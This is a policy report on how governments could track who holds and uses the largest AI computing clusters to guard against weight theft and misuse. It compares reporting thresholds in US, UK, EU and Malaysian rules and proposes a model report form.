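# Using information on who holds large AI computing clusters for security oversight

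## Large AI clusters, who holds them, and the two security threats

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised chips, joined by fast networks so that they can work on one task. Companies use clusters to train AI models on huge amounts of text and other data, and then to run the trained models for users. The chips are expensive, and most of them belong to a handful of American companies, which use some and rent out the rest. Since about 2023, governments and researchers have debated whether public authorities should know who holds and uses the largest clusters, partly for security reasons. A cluster can contain things that a foreign state or criminal group would like to steal, and such a group might also want to use the cluster itself.

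*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses the word "cluster" for any amount of computing power ("compute") that can be viewed as a single system, even if the chips are far apart. Usually they are together in one large data centre, because chips that share a task must keep exchanging results and distance slows the exchange. Crusoe (2025), a company that builds data centres, describes its campus at Abilene, Texas, as eight buildings, each with room for up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a single network. Whether that is one cluster or eight depends on the links between the buildings and on the definition a regulator picks.

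Chips differ in speed, so counting them is of little use. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure uses theoretical peak speed, and real performance varies with the task.

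### Owner, operator, tenant and customer

The owner of a cluster is whoever bought the chips. The operator runs the data centre, including the building, power, cooling and physical access. A tenant leases space in somebody else's data centre and puts its own chips there, an arrangement called colocation. The customer is whoever uses the compute, often by renting it over the internet. Google fills most of these roles for its own AI work. Elsewhere, as in Abilene, different companies fill them.

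A company called Lancium found the land there and provides the power infrastructure, as Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, reports. Crusoe (2024) announced that it would design, build and operate the first two buildings, with money from funds of the asset manager Blue Owl and from the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. Its announcement did not name the tenant, only a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" that had leased everything. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, identified the tenant, from earlier reports, as the cloud company Oracle. Oracle owns the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and OpenAI uses them. By November 2026 the campus held an estimated 1.02 million H100-equivalents and could supply its computing equipment with 824 megawatts. (Oracle had confirmed six of the eight buildings in September. Epoch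 AI inferred the last two from the pace of construction.)

Each of these companies knows something the others may not. Crusoe should know who enters the buildings, Oracle should know which chips are in which hall and which accounts can reach them, and OpenAI should know which models it keeps there. The power to intervene is also divided. Sastry and colleagues observe that whoever possesses a chip can normally stop others from using it, most crudely by unplugging it. At Abilene, Crusoe could presumably cut the electricity and Oracle could close the account, so a regulator with an urgent request would need to know which company to call.

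It would also need to know which building it was calling about. According to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026), Crusoe is putting up two more buildings and a power plant for Microsoft beside the campus, after OpenAI decided against expanding there. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and increasingly develops AI separately from it. A register that listed "Abilene" as one entry would not distinguish between the two companies' sites.

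### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that the five companies known in the industry as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter of the world total, some 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from chips Google designed itself, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world total.

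Epoch AI estimates ownership from chip sales, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending, not from a count of individual chips. The results vary with the method. Epoch AI has also put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. These estimates support nothing more precise than "around 70%, and rising". Deciding who owns a chip also takes judgement. Epoch AI attributes chips to the company that controls them, without applying strict legal criteria, although outside investors or the data centre's developer may own part of them.

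The estimates are mostly based on sales. They count a chip when its maker books the revenue, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches it on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. The ownership figures are also grouped by the owner's nationality, not by the chips' location, so an American company's data centre abroad counts as American.

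The Chinese figure covers only chips that companies in mainland China bought through official channels. It excludes chips smuggled past US export controls and compute that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist of more than 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024, with wide uncertainty, and doubts that smuggling comes near the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the American companies. The omissions therefore matter little for economic comparisons of national totals, but they matter more for security, because an official looking for malicious users most needs to know about smuggled chips and offshore rentals.

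A little under a quarter of the world's AI compute is held outside the five hyperscalers and China. Its owners include newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and dozens of smaller ones, as well as ventures supported by governments outside the United States, ordinary companies that want their own machines, and scientific laboratories. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this group. A malicious customer looking for the provider that asks the fewest questions may well find it here, and a rule designed around the five hyperscalers would miss that provider.

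### Who uses it

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's largest users of AI compute but would hardly appear on a list of owners. Cloud companies own virtually all of the compute the two labs use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover compute used for research, training and running finished models.

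| Developer | Compute used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
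| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI itself |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips among these laboratories, advertising systems and, at Google, cloud customers. The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is about 38% of the compute in operation if the total was 16 million, and about half if it was 12 million. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half, with OpenAI at 10–15%. A regulator that watched only these five developers would therefore miss about half or more of the world's AI compute.

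An ownership register can also be accurate and still not show a change that matters for security. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a direct competitor. The deal changed the models in the building, and so the reasons for breaking into it, but not the owner.

The same compute can be rented more than once. For example, Microsoft rents compute from smaller cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers. Cloud companies also run other developers' models on their own machines and sell access to them, which leaves copies of a model on hardware that its developer may not control. Whether one counts these machines changes the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10–25%. This choice matters less for security, because a copy of a model is worth stealing no matter whose machines it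 is on.

Sastry and colleagues conceded in 2024 that a regulator can learn "only so much" about how chips are used from their location and ownership. They proposed that cloud providers check who their customers are and report very large users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also argues that without know-your-customer checks or something like them, the US government cannot know how China uses compute or how Chinese users get round the existing rules.

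### Theft and misuse

Theft means taking something valuable from a cluster or from companies connected to it. The main target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Thieves may also want chips, chip designs, or the methods used to develop a model.

Misuse means that a malicious actor obtains compute and does harm with it, for instance by running a model that helps write computer viruses. The actor might rent the compute, perhaps through a front company, or hijack an honest customer's account. It might also acquire chips by diversion, which means moving them to a place or user other than the one declared.

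A regulator needs different information to judge each threat. For theft, it needs to know what a cluster contains, who would want it and who can get at it, and the customer is usually the likely victim. For misuse, it needs to know who the customer is and what the customer is doing, because the customer is the suspect unless somebody has hijacked its account, which would make it a victim.

The two threats also differ in whether the damage can be undone. Sastry and colleagues note that a provider who detects an intruder using its chips can easily throw the intruder out, but nobody can recall copied weights. Running one copy of a large model also takes far less hardware than training it did, "perhaps only a few dozen chips" by their 2024 estimate. A cluster's size is therefore a much better guide to the risk of misuse than to the risk of theft. Training a powerful model takes a great many chips,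 but a thief can steal one from a modest cluster that only serves it to users, because the weights there are the same as at the campus that trained it.

One crime can lead to the other. A group that has stolen a model needs somewhere to run it, and may use rented or diverted chips. A suspicious rental may therefore be the first sign of a theft that happened months earlier at another company.

### Few places to watch, and each a target

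Five companies based in the United States own around 70% of the world's AI compute, and an American regulator could reach them all by writing to them. The largest sites are few and easy to notice. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the top three that it tracks at about 1,037 megawatts for New Carlisle (which Amazon built for Anthropic), 946 for Colossus 2 and 824 for Abilene. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

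An attacker can use the same list to find targets. Abilene now holds roughly as much compute as Epoch AI's figures imply for all Chinese companies together at the end of 2025. It holds about twelve times as much as Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which has 81,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A spy who recruits one employee at a shared contractor could get close to several developers. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator that collected reports on compute use would itself become a "uniquely attractive target" for commercial and state espionage, and that even a staff member who changes jobs could take valuable knowledge along.

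When the threat is large-scale misuse, concentration probably helps the regulator more than the attacker, since anyone who needs tens of thousands of chips has few sellers to choose from. Theft of model weights is different because the thief has to succeed only once, at whichever site guards its copy worst, and that site need not be one of the largest.

### From information to action

Shortly before the paper by Sastry and colleagues appeared, a US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The paper set out the reasoning for such reporting at length. Sastry and 18 colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and various universities, argued that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to trace, while compute has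 four properties that make it governable. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and a great deal of power. Compute is excludable, meaning that its holder can deny it to others, and it is quantifiable. The chips also come from a supply chain with very few firms at the critical steps.

The largest clusters have grown since then. The paper's example of an AI supercomputer had 20,000 H100 chips and drew a little over 25 megawatts. Abilene's capacity is more than thirty times that, which strengthens the argument that the largest clusters can be detected. The paper acknowledges that an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run in it.

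The security case for disclosure depends on four successive steps. A regulator first obtains information on who holds a cluster and who uses it. It then judges how exposed the cluster is to theft and misuse. Based on that judgement, it decides what to ask the holder, such as who can copy model weights or how the company checks new customers. Finally, the answers have to lead to action, such as repairing a weakness, turning a customer away or opening an investigation.

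Anyone with an internet connection can complete most of the first step for Abilene. The second step is also fairly easy because a leading developer uses the whole site, which makes theft of the model weights a more pressing worry than an unknown renter. Public sources do not show who can reach the weights, or whether Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI agree on which of them is responsible for stopping a thief. Only the companies can provide this information, and a regulator has to know enough to ask them for it.

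## Setting the reporting threshold and the contents of a report

A duty to report large clusters needs a definition of "large" and a list of what must be reported. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, proposed a rule that would have supplied both (Federal Register, 2024). The rule never took effect and parts of it were loosely drafted, but it is useful to study because its drafters had to turn a political instruction into numbers and dates.

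### The 2024 proposal

The instruction came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), included misuse by foreign adversaries among several concerns.

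On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, such models. A cloud company that only rented out chips might not have been on that list. The proposed rule would have replaced the one-off survey with an ongoing reporting duty and extended it to cluster holders.

Training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have triggered the duty. So would acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, if its machines were connected by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. Indirect links counted, so if machine A had a fast link to B, and B had one to C, all three belonged to the same cluster.

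Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter, on 15 January, April, July and October, of their plans for the six months after that date. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete a deficient answer and seven to clarify one. A company with nothing new could have said so in a short message, and after seven such quarters in a row it could have stopped reporting.

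The duty applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to anyone located in the United States, and to organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. An American company's data centre in Norway would therefore have been covered if the company ran it as a branch. The text did not mention foreign subsidiaries, which are legally separate companies, so a company might have been able to avoid reporting a cluster by owning it through a subsidiary.

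The rule had two other gaps. The order covered anyone who *possessed* a cluster, but the rule's operative text used the phrase "coming into possession", which leaves some doubt about clusters that a company already had. And the requirement to report location and total compute appeared in the rule's introduction, as part of a summary of the order. The regulation itself listed four topics for BIS's questions: training activities, model weights, safety test results, and other matters of safety or national security. The list was open-ended, so BIS could have asked a cloud company for an address and a chip count, but a company reading only the regulation would not have known that these were the main things BIS was supposed to find out.

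President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, so the proposal lost its mandate. The Defense Production Act does not depend on the order, so a later president could use the Act for a new survey, as long as Congress keeps the relevant section in force.

### Converting thresholds into chips

A threshold like 10^20 operations per second is hard to convert into a number of chips because an AI chip runs faster when it works with less precise numbers. An H100 does about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1.98 × 10^15 on 8-bit numbers. Reaching 10^20 would therefore take about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or about 50,500 in 8-bit.

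The BIS proposal did not specify which arithmetic precision to use when measuring a cluster's performance. A cluster as large as Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, would exceed the threshold if measured at 8-bit precision but not at 16-bit. Newer chips also offer 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster still, so the ambiguity has grown since 2024.

The proposal did settle two other questions, each of which can change the reported compute by a factor of two. Chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, and the rule counted this as two operations. It also excluded "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, because chip makers often advertise the doubled speed it allows. A company that copied that figure from a data sheet would report twice the compute that the rule counted.

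American export rules avoid the problem of precision by using total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For the H100, 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both come to about 15,800, so the holder gets the same result from either speed. A regulator writing a threshold today should probably use TPP for this reason alone. The 2024 threshold is about 1.6 billion TPP if it refers to 16-bit operations and 800 million if it refers to 8-bit operations.

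In November 2026 BIS issued a rule that requires a licence when chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. That is about 760 H100s, though The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives 750. The 2024 threshold was about 67 or 133 times as high, depending on the numerical precision.

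The gap exists because the rules have different purposes. The 2024 figure was meant to catch anyone able to train a leading model. A cluster doing 10^20 operations per second needs 10^6 seconds, or between 11 and 12 days, to reach the proposal's other trigger, 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their peak speed, and at 40% of peak this takes about a month. Even at their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years. But they could run a good number of copies of a trained model if each copy needs a few dozen chips, as Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024.

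The two rules also count different things. The 2024 proposal would have counted everything in a cluster, whoever used it, and required only a report. The 2026 rule counts only what goes to certain customers, and exceeding the limit requires a licence application. A limit of 760 chips for every cluster in the world would overwhelm a regulator with reports about universities and banks. Applying it only to customers from restricted countries produces far fewer cases.

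A third figure, between the other two, comes from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have let exporters send up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to any one recipient without individual permission, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

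None of these numbers suits the risk of theft, because that risk depends little on a cluster's size. A regulator worried about theft needs a different trigger, such as whether the cluster holds a leading model's weights.

### Splitting a cluster

Any threshold gives holders a reason to stay just below it. A company with 120,000 H100s, which together exceed 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, could place half of them in each of two buildings. Executive Order 14110 used a 10^20 threshold and provisionally defined a cluster as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", so the company would have had nothing to report. A later Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), used the same figure and also required the machines to be physically co-located.

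BIS dropped the words about co-location from its proposal, so whether two buildings counted as one cluster would have depended on the speed of the link between them. A company could have stayed under the threshold by running the link at 200 gigabits per second, even if the buildings were next door to each other. (The text did not say whether to add up the speeds of several slower links running side by side.) The slower link would hamper training one large model, since the chips have to keep exchanging results, but it would hardly affect serving finished models to users, because each copy runs on a small group of chips that seldom exchanges data with the other building. The speed test was therefore better at catching training than large-scale use.

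The November 2026 rule adds together the compute of data centres that share resources, balance workloads between them or replicate data, and treats them as a single whole, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the test in much the same way. Changing the cabling is less likely to evade this test, but the test is harder to check from outside, because a regulator can see the buildings and perhaps the fibre between them but not how the software divides the work.

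A holder can also split a cluster on paper by giving each half to a different subsidiary. A rule can prevent this by adding up everything under the same ultimate parent company. Another way to split a cluster is to spread deliveries over time. The Diffusion Rule's exception applied per calendar year, so a buyer could in principle have received 1,700 H100s in December and 1,700 more in January. Preventing this requires a limit on the recipient's total holdings, regardless of delivery date.

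The simplest answer to all of these is to set the rule for who must report separately from the rule for what they report. A company whose total holdings across all sites and affiliates exceed the threshold would have to list every site above a much lower floor, say 12 million TPP. A company that split a cluster would then still have to report, and would have more sites to list.

### Electricity, imports and type of provider

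A rule can also base the reporting threshold on electrical capacity, which a utility can confirm. In the United States, a bill on environmental reporting, H.R. 9183, would require annual reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from AI data centres with a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill covers "any facility or connected group", so it would also apply to capacity split across connected facilities.

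At Abilene, 824 megawatts supply about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1,240 per megawatt. At that rate, 50 megawatts would supply about 62,000. With the older chips in Sastry and colleagues' example, it would supply about 40,000. The environmental bill's 50-megawatt limit is therefore very close to the 8-bit reading of the BIS threshold, presumably by accident. The two will diverge because each new generation of chips does more work per watt, so a fixed electrical limit lets more and more compute go unreported. The reports would also be public except for confidential commercial information, which suits a rule about pollution better than one about espionage.

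The UK has chosen a threshold based on electrical power for security purposes and set it far lower. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, covered data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company ran the data centre only for its own use. At Abilene's ratio, 1 megawatt is about 1,240 H100-equivalents. But the threshold applies whether a data centre holds AI chips or ordinary servers, such as those for hospital records, so a list of qualifying data centres would not show how many AI chips are in the country.

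Malaysia intends to make companies that plan data centres disclose the operators, the locations and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) they bring in. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, described the plan on 12 November 2026, as reported in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). He wants to ensure that chips under US restrictions stay in the country. Companies would also have to disclose electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which adds that 55 of 117 approved data centre projects had begun operating.

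The plan has since narrowed. According to The Jakarta Post, Johari told a Malaysian newspaper that the disclosure would cover only GPUs under US export controls, so a Malaysian data centre full of Chinese-designed chips would have none to declare. That scope makes sense if the purpose is to satisfy Washington, but it is too narrow if Malaysia wants to know about every cluster that a malicious actor could use. The government expects to put the Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill before Parliament in 2027. For now, the ministry does not have details of the data centres' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and most have confidentiality agreements with their clients. He added that colocation operators may know little about the end users of the compute.

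An import count goes out of date as soon as chips move. Johari said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. To catch this, a regulator needs regular counts of installed chips to compare with import records. Tom's Hardware, quoted by The Vanguard USA, noted that the minister had not said whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect the sites. A count without models is not much use, since a thousand H100s have far more computing power than a thousand chips from 2018. The same article called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips from power consumption alone, although a large mismatch between power use and the reported count would be a reason to look more closely.

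The European Union bases its registration requirement on type of business. Under its NIS2 directive of 2022, providers of cloud and data centre services, generally those of medium size or larger, must register with national authorities, which pass most of the details to a register kept by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Providers must give their name, address, contact details, IP address ranges and the member states where they offer services, and report any changes within three months. The register does not cover chips or compute, and it lists the addresses of a company's offices, which may be in a different country from its machines. A company that runs a data centre only for its own use need not register as a data centre service provider.

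This is a poor way to learn about clusters, but it is quite useful for learning about sellers because it should include all the smaller AI cloud companies that would fall below any compute threshold, with a contact for each.

| Rule or proposal | Limit | Rough equivalent in H100s | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal, 2024 (abandoned) | 10^20 operations per second | 50,500 (8-bit) or 101,000 (16-bit) | One cluster |
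| H.R. 9183 (bill) | 50 megawatts | 40,000–62,000 | One facility or connected group |
| UK bill, as introduced | 1 megawatt, or 10 for own use | 800–1,240, or 8,000–12,400 | One data centre, with any equipment |
| AI Diffusion Rule exception, 2025 (rescinded) | 26,900,000 TPP a year | 1,700 | Shipments to one recipient |
| BIS rule, November 2026 | 12,000,000 TPP | 760 | Compute for companies based in restricted countries |
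| NIS2 | Medium-sized company | None | Sellers of cloud and data centre services |

### Objections, and requests for more

BIS asked for comments on its 2024 proposal. Critics, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected to the burden on companies, the frequency of reports and the use of compute as a stand-in for risk.

BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together. It thought that between zero and 15 companies, all of them large, were above the thresholds at the time. If there were 15, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or roughly two working weeks of one person's time each quarter, which is a trivial amount of work for a company with 50,000 AI chips. But the estimate came from the agency that wanted the rule, and the real burden would have depended on the questions BIS sent after each notice,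 which the rule did not limit. A company could reasonably have asked to see those questions first. Using a fixed form would address most of this objection.

The complaint about frequency is partly right. A data centre's location does not change, so reporting it every quarter is of no use. But its customers can change with a single contract, as they did when Anthropic took over the whole of Colossus 1, so quarterly reports on customers may be too infrequent. The November 2026 rule already requires monthly reports from American-headquartered companies that receive chips without a licence in five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. It would be sensible to ask for permanent facts once and for important changes within days.

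The third objection, which is the best-supported, is that rules triggered by a model's characteristics, such as its training compute, may soon be out of date and are difficult to update. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* and would instead regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models. LawAI, a legal research institute, accepts that compute is an imperfect measure of risk but thinks it works best as a clear, measurable and verifiable threshold. LawAI also calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy.

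Much of this dispute is about models and matters less for clusters. A training threshold uses compute to guess whether a model is dangerous, and the guess may be wrong, but a cluster threshold only identifies who has a lot of compute, which leaves little room for error. The regulator has to guess later, when it judges what the compute is for. Both kinds of threshold become outdated, though. At Abilene, where each chip counts for about two and a half H100s, 20,000 to 40,000 chips would now reach the 2024 line, and a single building has room for 50,000. A regulator that never raised its threshold would end up receiving reports on fairly ordinary sites.

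Other organisations wanted BIS to go further. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, called for a registry of chips, which would track each chip from owner to owner. Splitting a cluster would then not hide anything, and a missing chip would leave a gap in the list. But many millions of chips have already been sold, so a registry would be an enormous undertaking and would probably have to start with new ones. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked for a route by which companies' staff could report to the government. This costs little and would let employees tell the government if they know that their company's form is false.

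### The American bills of late 2026

Three serious bills on advanced AI are before Congress. Their published descriptions put the duties on developers, and none includes a requirement for cluster holders to report. The outline of the SAFE AI Act lists safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from leading laboratories (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

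The July version of the third bill in the U.S. Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has since changed, used a trigger that did not depend on clusters. It covered a "large frontier developer" that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had taken in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. This trigger would cover a developer that owns no chips but miss a cloud company that owns a million. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms that the regulator could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which would be awkward if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

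The government might still get some information on compute indirectly. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision of the SAFE AI Act that would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require developers to stay within bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, and CAISI could not enforce a bound on it without knowing how much each developer used. But it would learn only about the developers' share, which is probably less than half of the world's AI compute.

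A separate package from Senator Mark Warner would place both frontier models and the data centre infrastructure behind them under mandatory federal oversight, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

### A model report form

The form below includes the three facts that Executive Order 14110 called for and adds those that the later rules show were missing. A company would file if its holdings across all sites and affiliates exceeded 800 million TPP (about 50,500 H100s), or if any of its clusters, of any size, held the weights of a leading developer's unreleased model. It would complete one form for each site above 12 million TPP and for each smaller site that held such weights.

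| Field | What the holder enters | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Holder | Legal name, ultimate parent, and a contact who answers at night | Shows when several subsidiaries belong together, and gives the regulator someone to call |
| 2. Other companies on site | Operator, tenants and owner of the building | The company that can cut the power may not be the one that can close an account |
| 3. Location | Street address, building and hall | One campus can hold rival companies' clusters, and an inspector needs the right door |
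| 4. Chips | Number of each model, with serial numbers kept on file | Allows a comparison with import and sales records, and recalculation if the threshold changes |
| 5. Total compute | TPP, without sparsity, counting each multiply-and-add as two operations | Gives one figure that does not depend on the precision chosen |
| 6. Links | Other sites that share its workloads, and the speed of the connection | Reveals a cluster that somebody has split |
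| 7. Electricity | Rated capacity, and highest use in the past quarter | Provides a rough check on field 4 that a utility can confirm |
| 8. Large customers | Any customer with access to over 12 million TPP, and the headquarters of its ultimate parent | An ownership record says nothing about users, who are the main concern for misuse |
| 9. Valuable weights | Whether the site holds a leading developer's unreleased weights, and whose | A small cluster can be as good a target for theft as a large one |
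| 10. Changes | Chips moved, sold or scrapped since the last report and who received them, and additions planned within six months | Exposes diversion, and gives the regulator time to prepare for a new site |

Fields 1 to 3 need to be filled in fully only once, then corrected when something changes. Fields 4 to 7 need only quarterly figures. A new entry in field 8 or 9, or a transfer of chips in field 10, should reach the regulator within perhaps two weeks. The form has no questions about security practices because those questions need longer answers, and a regulator can choose them better once it knows what is at the site.

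At Abilene, Oracle would file as the owner of the chips and enter about 16 billion TPP in field 5, twenty times the threshold. It could not complete the form alone, because Crusoe has the best information for field 7 and only OpenAI can say for certain which of its models are in the building. The rule would therefore have to require operators and customers to give the holder the information it needs, or let them send it directly to the regulator if they would rather not share it with the holder.

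## Finding the clusters and checking what holders declare

A regulator with no legal power to demand answers can still fill in part of such a form from public sources. Chip makers' accounts, customs records, building permits and satellite images reveal the owners of most of the world's AI compute and the locations of many of the largest sites. Once companies have to file reports, the regulator can check those reports against the same sources. These sources all work best on large companies that aren't hiding anything, so the regulator also needs to know where each one fails.

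### Estimating ownership from company accounts

Epoch AI's ownership estimates start from chip makers' revenue, because the companies publish it but rarely publish the number of chips they sell. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI divides the revenue among the chip models on sale, then uses average prices from press and analysts' reports to estimate how many of each were sold.

It then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, so most of this work concerns its customers. Nvidia told investors that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data centre revenue during most of 2025, but did not give each company's share. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. Epoch AI averages such estimates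 and expresses them as shares of Nvidia's data centre revenue, about 21% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta.

Epoch AI checks its estimates against buyers' capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's part of Meta's capital spending would have shrunk in a year when Meta was spending far more, presumably on AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. It also corrects for discounts. If the largest buyers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, they get (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as their share of revenue implies. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, the correction adds 3–6% to their chip count.

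Finally, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times, picking each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, and reports the spread of the results. The width of the spread depends mostly on what a company publishes. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies, has disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip, and it publishes its megawatts every quarter. Epoch AI can therefore estimate that CoreWeave held between 811,000 and 866,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By contrast, Epoch AI's range for Meta's share of AMD's main chips is 30% to 60%.

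Estimates for single sites are another check on estimates of a company's total purchases. Epoch AI's method implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025, and Abilene, its largest project, had about 250,000 installed by September. It is plausible that half of Oracle's purchases went there. If the estimate for Abilene had been 600,000, at least one of the two estimates would have been wrong.

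The method classes roughly a quarter of Nvidia compute as "Other". Smaller cloud companies may own most of it, and the category overlaps with the government-backed ventures that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which brought in 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia's regulatory filings help little because they give the revenue shares of its largest direct customers without naming them, and many of those customers are manufacturers that build the chips into servers for other companies or organisations.

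The "Other" group is also probably the source of most smuggled chips. Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips Nvidia attributed to its biggest customers ended up in China illegally, and finds that most smuggled chips seem to pass through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. The ownership estimates are therefore least detailed for the group a regulator would most want to investigate.

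### Two surveys of individual sites

A researcher can also look for clusters one at a time instead of starting from sales. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. A language model extracted about 2,500 candidate names from more than 20,000 web pages. After adding existing lists and searching for details by hand, they had 501 systems from 2019 onwards. To be included, a system had to be on a single campus and have at least 1% of the computing power of the largest system at the time.

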